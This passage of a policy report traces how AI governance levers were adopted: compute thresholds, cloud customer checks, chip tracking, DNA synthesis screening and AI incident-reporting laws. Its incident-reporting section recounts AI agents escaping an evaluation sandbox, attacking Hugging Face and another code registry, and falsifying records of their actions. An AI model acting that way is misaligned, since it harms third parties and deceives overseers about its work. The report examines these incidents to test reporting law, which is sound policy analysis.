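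A further reply, made by Pilz, Heim and Brown in 2023, is that efficiency gains also help the largest developers. A company with the best algorithms and the most chips will usually be the first to reach a dangerous new capability, and it will probably use enough compute to cross the threshold. This is a good defence of rules that give early warning, such as reporting and testing, but not of a rule meant to keep a capability out of everyone's hands, since smaller developers can reach the same capability later with less compute. The thresholds that governments adopted mostly trigger reporting and testing, so the objection is less serious for them than it would be for a cap on training.

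Neither reply covers specialised models that need little compute but are still dangerous, which Sastry and colleagues list as a separate risk. The lower threshold for biological models in Biden's order partly addressed this risk, but that threshold ended with the order.

### Customer checks by cloud providers

A developer that can't buy chips can rent them, so researchers proposed that cloud providers should know who their customers are. The government had the basic idea first. In January 2021, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Commerce Department to make US cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers, in order to stop hackers from using American servers. Biden's 2023 order extended the plan to AI. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim published a detailed scheme for AI compute in the same month as Biden's order, which is too late to show much foresight.

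In January 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce combined the two orders in a single proposal, the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*. It would require cloud providers to collect a foreign customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses before opening an account, and to keep the records for two years after closing it. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, providers would also have to report any transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks.

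The rule on identity checks and AI training reports for cloud providers was still only a proposal in 2026. Trump's revocation of Biden's order removed the basis for the reports, but the identity checks rest on Trump's own order from 2021. Nearly six years after that order called for rules on identity checks, no cloud provider is yet required to carry them out.

A narrower version became binding through the November 2026 export rule on overseas data centres. Suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if they know a data centre will give companies from China or other countries the rule targets more computing power than the rule allows. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers should obtain records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information,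 the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping.

The rule became binding on 19 November 2026, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). Overseas data centres that were already serving these customers have 90 days, until February 2027, to obtain a licence. Inquisitr wrongly gave that deadline as the rule's start date.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US government's measure of chip speed. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, puts this at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40% of peak speed, which is typical for large training runs, 750 H100s would need about 13 months to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations and more than a decade to perform 10<sup>26</sup>. The limit therefore works somewhat like a training threshold. It also avoids one weakness of training thresholds, because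 it counts the capacity a customer can use, whether for training models or running them.

The new checks count as half a match under the same-lever rule. Researchers wanted cloud providers to identify who was training powerful models, but the checks mainly establish whether a customer is Chinese and don't apply to data centres inside the United States.

The rule may also be legally vulnerable. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had previously advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. The department had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would let it regulate that service, but Congress has not passed the bill.

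### Tracking chips

Shavit's 2023 paper proposed monitoring the chip supply chain so that nobody could secretly gather enough untracked chips for a large training run. Muehlhauser's list, published a month later, also included chip tracking. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, Brass and Aarne (2024) worked out how to verify roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away.

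Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42 to 0, days after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with smuggling Nvidia chips. ZDNet Korea (2026) reported that the charges had prompted the vote, and that the committee's version did not force companies to put tracking technology in their chips.

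The committee's text lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including location signals and periodic inspections, and gives it up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Laiba Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, sensibly objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that a data centre that knows when inspectors are coming can move smuggled chips before they arrive.

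The technology's feasibility became a political question. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

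Nvidia's later behaviour supports Foster's account. The company already had software, Fleet Intelligence, that could locate its chips, but it was optional for customers when Tom's Hardware described it in *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the software at non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 data centre chips. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse it.

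No government requires location verification, so it counts as voluntary on the adoption scale, though this may change soon. In early December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to put the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the final version would require "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If the Commerce Department let companies use inventory monitoring instead, the act would require them to track chips but not to verify their location.

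A measure added to the defence bill can still be removed before the bill becomes law, as happened the year before, when Nvidia and the White House got another chip bill stripped out. But Nvidia's position was much weaker in December 2026, after the Megaspeed scandal and the 11-day absence of its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

Some limited chip tracking is already required. Under the November rule, suppliers that use the exemption for US-owned companies in the five countries with a high risk of diversion must send the government monthly reports. According to National Law Review, the reports list the product, quantity, buyer and destination. They resemble part of the chip registry that researchers proposed, but cover only a small part of the world market and do not show whether a chip later moves.

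### Controls built into chips

The most ambitious proposals would have the hardware help enforce rules. Brundage and colleagues called for security features in AI chips in 2020. In Shavit's more detailed 2023 design, each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, and the developer would keep records of the training run. An inspector could then check that the recorded run would have produced the snapshot and that it had followed the rules. Sastry and colleagues described further options, including limits on how many chips can work together, remote enforcement, and a requirement that several parties approve a risky training run.

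No government has adopted any of these proposals. The House committee's version of the Chip Security Act did not require chips to have a remote shutdown function. Nvidia has campaigned against "kill switches", which it argues hackers could exploit. Foreign buyers also have reason to distrust a chip that the US government can disable. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chip had such a function, which the company denied.

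Sastry and colleagues had warned that the mechanisms varied greatly in readiness and some still needed fundamental research. This judgement has held up fairly well for controls built into chips. But readiness alone would have been a poor guide to how easily a mechanism could be adopted. Cloud providers could have checked customers' identities in 2021 with methods that banks already used, but the US government still does not require them to.

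## Why did DNA synthesis screening take two decades to become policy?

Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which set the US compute threshold, also directed agencies that fund biological research to make researchers buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen their orders. George Church, a Harvard synthetic biologist, had proposed screening every order nearly two decades earlier, in June 2004. The current US policy dates from 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. Most of the delay came after 2010, when leading companies were already screening voluntarily and a legal requirement seemed less urgent.

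Screening is now common on lists of AI policies because a person who used AI to design a pathogen would still need to get its DNA made. But the idea came from biosecurity researchers, and AI strategists took it up later. Its adoption is therefore weak evidence that AI strategists can foresee new levers, though it is better evidence of whether they can pick out promising ones developed in another field.

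### What a screening company checks

DNA is a chain of chemical units called nucleotides. A researcher can order DNA online by sending the sequence of nucleotides to a manufacturer. A company that screens orders first uses software to compare the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a "sequence of concern", meaning DNA linked to something dangerous, staff look into the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. Gammack, who runs the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is costly, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue.

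Some laboratories print DNA on the premises with a benchtop synthesizer. No outside company makes this DNA, so the machine has to screen the sequences itself or send them to a screening service.

### From Church's proposal to voluntary guidance

In 2002, scientists at Stony Brook in New York made a working poliovirus from synthetic DNA. One of them told the *New York Times* that the experiment was a warning about terrorism. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) trace what followed in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. In 2004, the geneticist George Church proposed that companies screen all DNA orders against the government's list of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. He also proposed licences for DNA-making machines and chemicals, and suggested a clearinghouse to investigate suspicious orders. Only the screening proposal closely resembles later policy.

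Church may not have been the first to think of screening DNA orders. Blue Heron Biotech, founded in 1999, was among the first companies to screen its orders, and it agreed to test screening software after the anthrax letters of 2001. If it was screening before Church's proposal of June 2004, the industry had the idea before researchers did.

The lever that the US government eventually adopted also came from a different source. In December 2006 the government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended mandatory common standards for screening. It also recommended tying federal research money to the use of companies that comply, which is very close to the policy of November 2026. Six months earlier, a *Guardian* reporter had used an invented company name to buy a short piece of the smallpox genome and have it delivered to a house in London.

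The 2007 report *Synthetic Genomics: Options for Governance*, by Garfinkel, Endy, Epstein and Friedman, is closer to strategy research. It set out options for DNA companies, owners of benchtop machines, and users, such as requiring companies to screen with approved software. But it made no recommendations, so it identified the lever without predicting that anyone would adopt it. Epstein co-wrote both this report and the 2026 history, so the history is well informed but not independent.

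Officials chose voluntary guidelines over law. A federal interagency working group convened in June 2007 argued that officials could update guidelines as the science changed and would not need a new regulator to enforce them.

Seven DNA synthesis companies formed a consortium in 2006, partly to lobby for better rules before anything bad happened. In December 2004 Congress had made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law defined the virus so broadly that companies feared an innocent order could involve them in a felony. The consortium relied on volunteers and later became inactive.

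In November 2009 two other industry groups separately announced codes of practice. One of them, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), became the main industry body. In October 2010 the Department of Health and Human Services issued guidance that *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* describes as the first from any national government. The guidance was voluntary even for researchers with federal grants.

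### Why the guidance stayed voluntary for so long

Voluntary screening worked well enough to weaken the case for a law. In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, which had helped to produce the 2007 report, found that compliance with the guidance was pervasive. It also pointed out that federally funded researchers bought so much synthetic DNA that a condition on their grants would give companies a strong incentive to comply. The advisory board had suggested this in 2006, but the federal government did not act on it until 2023.

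Scientists also disagreed about what to screen for. A law requiring screening has to define dangerous DNA, and the National Academies concluded in 2010 that nobody could yet predict from a sequence alone whether it would cause disease. The guidance therefore relied on existing lists of regulated pathogens and toxins. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, welcomed the guidance and urged the government to resist calls for stricter oversight, partly because a database of dangerous sequences would be expensive and quickly out of date. By 2021 Gronvall was testifying in favour of a Maryland bill to certify DNA companies. The Maryland Tech Council, an industry group, replied that this was a job for the federal government, and the bill never reached a floor vote.

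Other experts doubted the danger was large. They argued that access to DNA was not the main obstacle, because making a pathogen takes laboratory skills that are hard to write down or teach. Epstein and colleagues report that some people still consider screening requirements largely performative.

The government was also slow to update its guidance, despite promising regular reviews. In January 2018 Canadian scientists published a method for making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. Officials held several meetings that year about revising the guidance, but the effort lapsed. They started again in August 2020, published a draft in April 2022, and finished in October 2023, 13 years after the original. The new version lowered the minimum length for screening from 200 nucleotides to 50 and extended the guidance to RNA and benchtop machines.

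### A funding rule, withdrawn and then replaced

Biden's order came out in the same month and went further by making screening a condition of federal research money. The White House published the details in April 2024, in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, and revised them in September. Federally funded researchers would have to buy from companies that declared they followed the framework. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, companies would have to screen sequences of 200 nucleotides or more from 26 April 2025, and of 50 or more from 13 October 2026.

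Nobody had worked out how to verify these declarations. The order had required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write technical standards and the Department of Homeland Security to develop tests of the screening systems. Neither agency had finished when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first stage was due to begin, Trump signed Executive Order 14292. It gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework and strengthen enforcement. It also asked for a strategy to cover research without federal funding, due by November 2025. The replacement came 15 months after the 3 August 2025 deadline. In the meantime, researchers told Epstein and colleagues that they were unsure which rules applied. Some thought the 2024 framework had cancelled the 2023 guidance and that withdrawing the framework had left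 nothing in place.

Federal screening policy counts as reversed on the adoption scale for this period. Unlike most reversals, this one came from an administration that said it wanted a stricter version of the policy.

### What the November 2026 policy requires

The new policy, NSTM-6, requires anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another grantee, to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that NIST has verified, verify its customers, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years (Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). The requirements take effect in phases over 340 days, according to 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*,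 a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*.

The biggest change since 2024 is that companies no longer vouch for their own screening. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test both the software and the suppliers. Drew Endy, a co-author of the 2007 report, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. The 2024 framework asked suppliers to report suspicious orders, and the operators of the screening software will now also send flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI.

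Benchtop machines may run only jobs that verified software has authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. The 2024 framework had covered only their sale. Gronvall objects that the new rule applies only to new machines, while many older ones are already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back the older machines or offer trade-ins, but does not require it.

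Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

How well this works will depend on NIST, whose duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Endy said that NIST had a lot to do in a short time and might not get the money.

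The policy also leaves out buyers without federal funding. These laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from a supplier that screens nothing. *A risk-based framework* cites an estimate that 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Suppliers that serve both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone, and Kevin Esvelt, a biosecurity researcher at MIT, hopes they will. But a supplier with no federally funded customers has little reason to pay for screening. The 2025 order called for a strategy to reach these buyers. The new policy only tells agencies to implement its requirements in a way that encourages screening of all orders.

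NSTM-6 is therefore executive policy on the adoption scale, like the Biden framework it replaced.

### What changed the politics

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) counts three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018, and 18 between 2022 and early 2026. The count includes letters, strategies and bills, so it measures attention better than adoption. Three of the 18 came shortly before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, so alarm about chatbots cannot have started the rise. But one of the three was a letter from Representative Anna Eshoo about biosecurity risks from AI.

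Mehta and Hopkins credit national-security concerns in both parties, industry support for binding rules, and a series of incidents. US intelligence agencies said publicly in 2021 that North Korea had produced biological weapons, and from 2022 their annual assessments also discussed Russia, China and Iran. Screening appealed to politicians who were especially worried about China. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican who introduced the main Senate bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, said that American biotechnology was too important to fall into the hands of "bad actors". Idaho Business Review's *US lawmakers introduce bill to screen sales of potentially dangerous synthetic DNA* (2026) adds that a House committee had raised concerns about the DNA company GenScript's ties to China. GenScript was one of the five founders of the IGSC, but belonging to this voluntary scheme did not settle the doubts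 in Congress.

Companies that already screened DNA orders supported a legal requirement because it would impose the same cost on their competitors. As DNA became cheaper, expert review of suspicious orders took up a larger share of the cost, so companies that skipped it could undercut those that did not. Mehta and Hopkins warn that such rules could entrench large companies, which can afford compliance more easily. Hovde, Weathers and Franz argue in *Competitive Compliance* (2026) that uniform standards would do the opposite, and cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening.

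The incidents explain less of the rise in activity. Mehta and Hopkins mention the *Guardian*'s smallpox order and the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, but both happened more than 15 years before it. The horsepox work of 2018 led to a few meetings. The COVID-19 pandemic is a more plausible cause, because it made politicians take biological threats seriously shortly before the rise. In 2024 Esvelt and two colleagues reported that 36 of 38 companies had been willing to supply DNA that the researchers thought screening should have stopped. The IGSC called the test misleading, because the companies knew the orders were connected to well-known MIT laboratories.

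Mehta and Hopkins describe the result as a policy window in Kingdon's sense. The description fits, but Kingdon's framework would not have helped a forecaster much. Officials had recognised the problem and had a workable proposal by 2010, and the framework offers no way to predict that political support would take another decade.

### When AI strategists took up the lever

Muehlhauser's April 2023 list of 12 ideas for US AI policy does not include synthesis screening, which Biden adopted six months later as part of an order on AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, sent the White House *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (Weathers, 2025) in July 2025, in response to an order Trump had already signed. By then administrations of both parties had committed to screening, so it took little foresight to see that screening was tractable.

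The best-known endorsement came on 3 June 2026, when the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, two US think tanks, published an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory that session. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, as did Gammack and many life scientists and former officials. The trade publication *Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News* printed the text as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

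The signatories called the evidence on present-day biological threats from AI "genuinely mixed" and wrote that the case for screening did not depend on any particular view of AI. They were more worried about the trend, since AI systems now outperform expert virologists on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields.

AI companies also had very little to lose by supporting the proposal because, as ChinaTalk observes, the burden falls on DNA suppliers rather than AI developers. The larger suppliers already wanted binding rules, so almost nobody with influence had a strong reason to oppose them. AI strategists chose this lever well, but by the time they chose it, the politics were unusually easy.

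### Laws that would cover every buyer

California has gone further than the federal government. A 2022 law required the state university system to write guidance for buying DNA from companies with safeguards. AB 1864, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, applies to every company that makes synthetic DNA or benchtop DNA synthesizers in California or sells them to customers there, regardless of who pays. The Assembly approved the final version 77 to 0. The law sets penalties of up to $5,000 a day (GovBuddy, *AB 1864*, 2026).

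The California law requires companies to follow the federal framework of September 2024, which barely had time to take effect before Trump ordered his officials to revise or replace it. The law keeps that version as its standard unless the legislature changes it, and makes most of the framework's recommendations mandatory. The standard is weaker than NSTM-6 because companies vouch for their own compliance, and the framework's stricter second stage does not apply until October 2027. But the law covers the private buyers that NSTM-6 leaves out. It is not yet in force, since California laws normally take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them.

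New York has its own bill, which passed the Assembly in March 2026 and then went to the Senate's health committee, according to PolicyRisk's *Relates to the operation of gene synthesis providers* (2026).

Congress has two main bills on screening. Cotton and Klobuchar's S. 3741, introduced on 29 January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to make DNA suppliers screen their orders and customers. Penalties could reach $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for companies, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which still lists the bill as introduced. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026) shows that the House bill, introduced on 31 August, is with the Energy and Commerce Committee. Both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027. NTI is already asking the sponsors to combine them into one bill for the next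 Congress.

The UK government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require all companies that sell synthetic DNA in the EU to screen, with penalties of up to 5% of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. On the adoption scale, screening therefore counts as voluntary in the UK and not adopted in the EU.

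### How long each step took

The table measures each step from Church's proposal in June 2004 and from the options report in October 2007.

| Step | Date | Grade | Since Church's proposal | Since the options report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry codes of practice | November 2009 | Voluntary | 5 years 5 months | 2 years 1 month |
| First US guidance | October 2010 | Voluntary | 6 years 4 months | 3 years |
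| Biden's executive order | October 2023 | Executive policy | 19 years 4 months | 16 years |
| Executive Order 14292 | May 2025 | Reversed | 20 years 11 months | 17 years 7 months |
| NSTM-6 issued | November 2026 | Executive policy | 22 years 5 months | 19 years 1 month |
| California's AB 1864 due to take effect | January 2027 | Binding law in force, in California only | 22 years 7 months | 19 years 3 months |
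| NSTM-6 due in full force | October 2027 | Executive policy | 23 years 4 months | 20 years |
| Federal law covering all buyers | None by December 2026 | Not adopted | 22 years 6 months so far | 19 years 2 months so far |

The US government published voluntary guidance six years after Church's proposal, and Biden's order came 13 years after that. A 2007 prediction that the government would adopt screening within five years would have been right if voluntary guidance counts as adoption, but off by 11 years if only executive policy or law counts.

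The delay may also have reduced what the lever can achieve. In February 2026, two staff members at Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, explained in an essay that Mehta and Hopkins cite why they were "doubling down" on screening after evaluating more than 200 other physical chokepoints. But in November, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) warned in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that advances in biology and AI mean many current screening methods may be inadequate without updates. They welcomed NSTM-6 and remain optimistic that better software will help, but said they would give screening a lower priority if it became less robust than they had hoped.

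The world has more than 700 known suppliers of synthetic DNA or benchtop machines, and *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of them have screening that outsiders can identify. The paper sets a goal for more than 80% of these suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030.

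## How did AI incident reporting become a legal duty?

AI incident reporting became law in about five years, while DNA synthesis screening took two decades to become policy. In November 2020, a non-profit coalition announced a public database of AI failures. By January 2026, the EU and California required developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to a government office. These laws mostly cover harm that has already happened, but the aviation system that inspired them depends on learning from near misses.

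### The aviation model

Air safety investigators distinguish accidents from incidents. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) gives the example of a small cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew put it out quickly and an accident if it burns them first. The same faults often cause both, so an airline that hears about another airline's fire can fix its own wiring before anyone gets hurt.

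Incident reporting only works if people are willing to report their own mistakes. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics, removed the names and published the lessons. The aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it promptly. McGregor credits shared records with much of the improvement in air safety, and cites an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. Aircraft and training also improved, so the figure doesn't show how much reporting contributed.

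McGregor built the AI Incident Database for the Partnership on AI, a coalition of technology companies and civil society groups. The database began with more than 1,000 reports, mostly press articles, about events ranging from the Boeing 737 MAX crashes to a man's arrest after software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". It accepts near misses, but those inside a company's laboratory seldom reach a newspaper, and *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) points out that such collections rely on media coverage and public submissions.

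### Who proposed a legal duty first?

McGregor names three people who were already keeping lists of AI failures on Google Docs or GitHub, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) dates the first initiatives to 2018. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, the 2020 report that also recommended measuring compute, called on companies to share information about incidents. None of these efforts would have required developers to report incidents.

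The first formal proposal for a legal duty seems to have been the European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021, which would have required providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Muehlhauser's list, which included mandatory incident reporting, came out two years later. For the most capable models, the list may still have preceded the EU by a few months, because EU lawmakers only added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT's release.

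Think tanks published detailed reports on AI incident reporting when the EU law was nearly finished. In a CSET paper, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) found no concerted US effort to collect information about AI incidents and proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting. Later that year, Shaffer Shane made the case for incident reporting to the British government in *AI incident reporting*, a report for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank. He warned that officials would otherwise learn about new kinds of harm from the news, and noted that the EU and the US and Chinese governments already considered incident reporting critical.

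Shaffer Shane's report matches the later laws less closely than its title suggests, because none of its three immediate steps would have put a legal duty on AI developers. The steps were for the government to report incidents in its own use of AI, ask regulators where the worst gaps were, and build the capacity to investigate incidents, possibly with a pilot database.

### What the laws require

| Law | Who must report | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report | Start |
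|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The same list | 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident | The authority of the country where it happened | August 2026 in the original Act |
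| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same developers, if their models are developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same four kinds | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |

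The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines the four kinds of incident. Two are unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, but only if they cause death or injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent danger of death or serious injury must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

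SB 53 covers more than incident reporting. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, according to CalMatters (2025).

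New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she objected to the bill's broad duties, which she said it imposed "without adequate specificity". The amendment became law in March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, it cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It also replaced New York's definition of an incident with California's. The original definition had included stolen model weights and critical failures of safety controls, even if no one was injured, as long as they gave evidence of a greater risk of critical harm.

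The EU's position is less settled. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, on which Article 73 depends, until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. Article 55 doesn't depend on those rules, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* explains that the Commission's 2025 draft guidance on serious incidents explicitly covers only Article 73.

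On the adoption scale, incident reporting is therefore binding law in the EU, under Article 55, and in California. New York's duty doesn't count as in force until January. Illinois has a similar law, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Congress has not made incident reporting law, although Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, introduced a bill on it in May 2024.

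### How a cyberattack can fall outside the duty

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 AI agents were involved, and about 700 took part in the attack. Some agents falsified records of what they had done. A reporting system ought to catch this kind of warning, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* shows how the incident could fall outside Article 55 of the Act.

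The Act counts an incident as serious only if it leads to one of four listed outcomes. Nobody died or was badly hurt in the attack. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and nothing made public points to a serious enough breach of fundamental rights. The remaining outcome is serious harm to property, which in this part of the Act seems to mean physical objects, and the attack damaged none. Under a literal reading of the definition, OpenAI did not have to report the attack.

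The Commission has tried to close this gap. Its guidelines also cover "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model", such as a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment. The Institute argues that if the guidelines cover a breach caused by the model itself, they should also cover a model's attack on another company. The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, similarly calls for a report when a model directly or indirectly leads to such a breach. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, and signing the code is voluntary.

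Unreleased models pose a further problem because the Act applies to models on the EU market. The main attacker was an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, while the incident was under way. Sol's involvement probably brought the incident within the Act, and a useful report then had to describe the internal model too. If only the internal model had been involved, OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting.

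OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. It did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of code packages, with hundreds of uploads, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The Institute suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI did not report the May incident.

California's definition fits the attack no better. Without an injury or catastrophic damage, only the deception category could apply. The falsified records might qualify, since the evaluation was testing hacking rather than deception, but OpenAI would still have to judge that they showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law also covers only models above the compute threshold, and there isn't enough public information to tell whether the internal model exceeded it.

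### How much of the aviation model survived?

The California and New York laws mostly leave out near misses. Of their four categories of reportable incidents, only deception doesn't require harm. The experts whom California consulted recommended tracking near misses as well as failures in their June 2025 report, according to Fisher Phillips' *California unveils landmark AI policy blueprint*. The summaries of internal risks may reveal some problems before they cause harm, but each developer decides which risks to assess, so a developer that looks less carefully has less to disclose.

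California's SB 53 also makes little provision for finding out why something went wrong. A report must give the incident's date, a short description, the reason it qualifies as reportable, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The law lets developers send more information later but doesn't require it, and it doesn't give the emergency office power to order an investigation.

Other developers learn very little from the reports. California officials may share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but SB 53 has no provision for warning other companies whose models might fail in the same way. The public gets an anonymised annual summary, starting by January 2027 in California and in 2028 in New York under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

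Self-reporting is also less protected under the EU AI Act than in aviation. The Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but a company can still face penalties for what caused the incident. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the AI Office promise to treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and focus on monitoring rather than punishing them.

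### Why did this lever spread?

Lawmakers could copy most of the reporting duty from other industries. The EU's deadlines for reporting incidents involving high-risk AI are 2, 10 and 15 days, the same three that EU law already sets for medical devices. New York's 72-hour deadline matches the one its Department of Financial Services sets for banks and insurers to report cyberattacks. These matching deadlines are better evidence that precedent influenced lawmakers than general praise for aviation's incident reporting, and they suggest that officials looked to the regulations they knew best.

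The duty also burdened companies less than the alternatives. SB 53 was a compromise after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the stricter SB 1047 in 2024. In July 2025, SB 53 required annual outside audits, according to a California State Assembly analysis from that month, but the final law dropped them and kept incident reporting. The maximum fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the RAISE Act, according to Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, although a political fund backed by OpenAI's president planned to campaign against the bill's sponsor.

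Companies sometimes find reporting burdensome, however. When California legislators considered a separate bill on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, the industry's main objection seemed to disappear once they removed the bill's incident reporting system, according to another California State Assembly analysis. That bill applied to infrastructure operators. A reporting duty is much easier to accept when it applies to a few rich AI developers and is triggered mainly by disasters.

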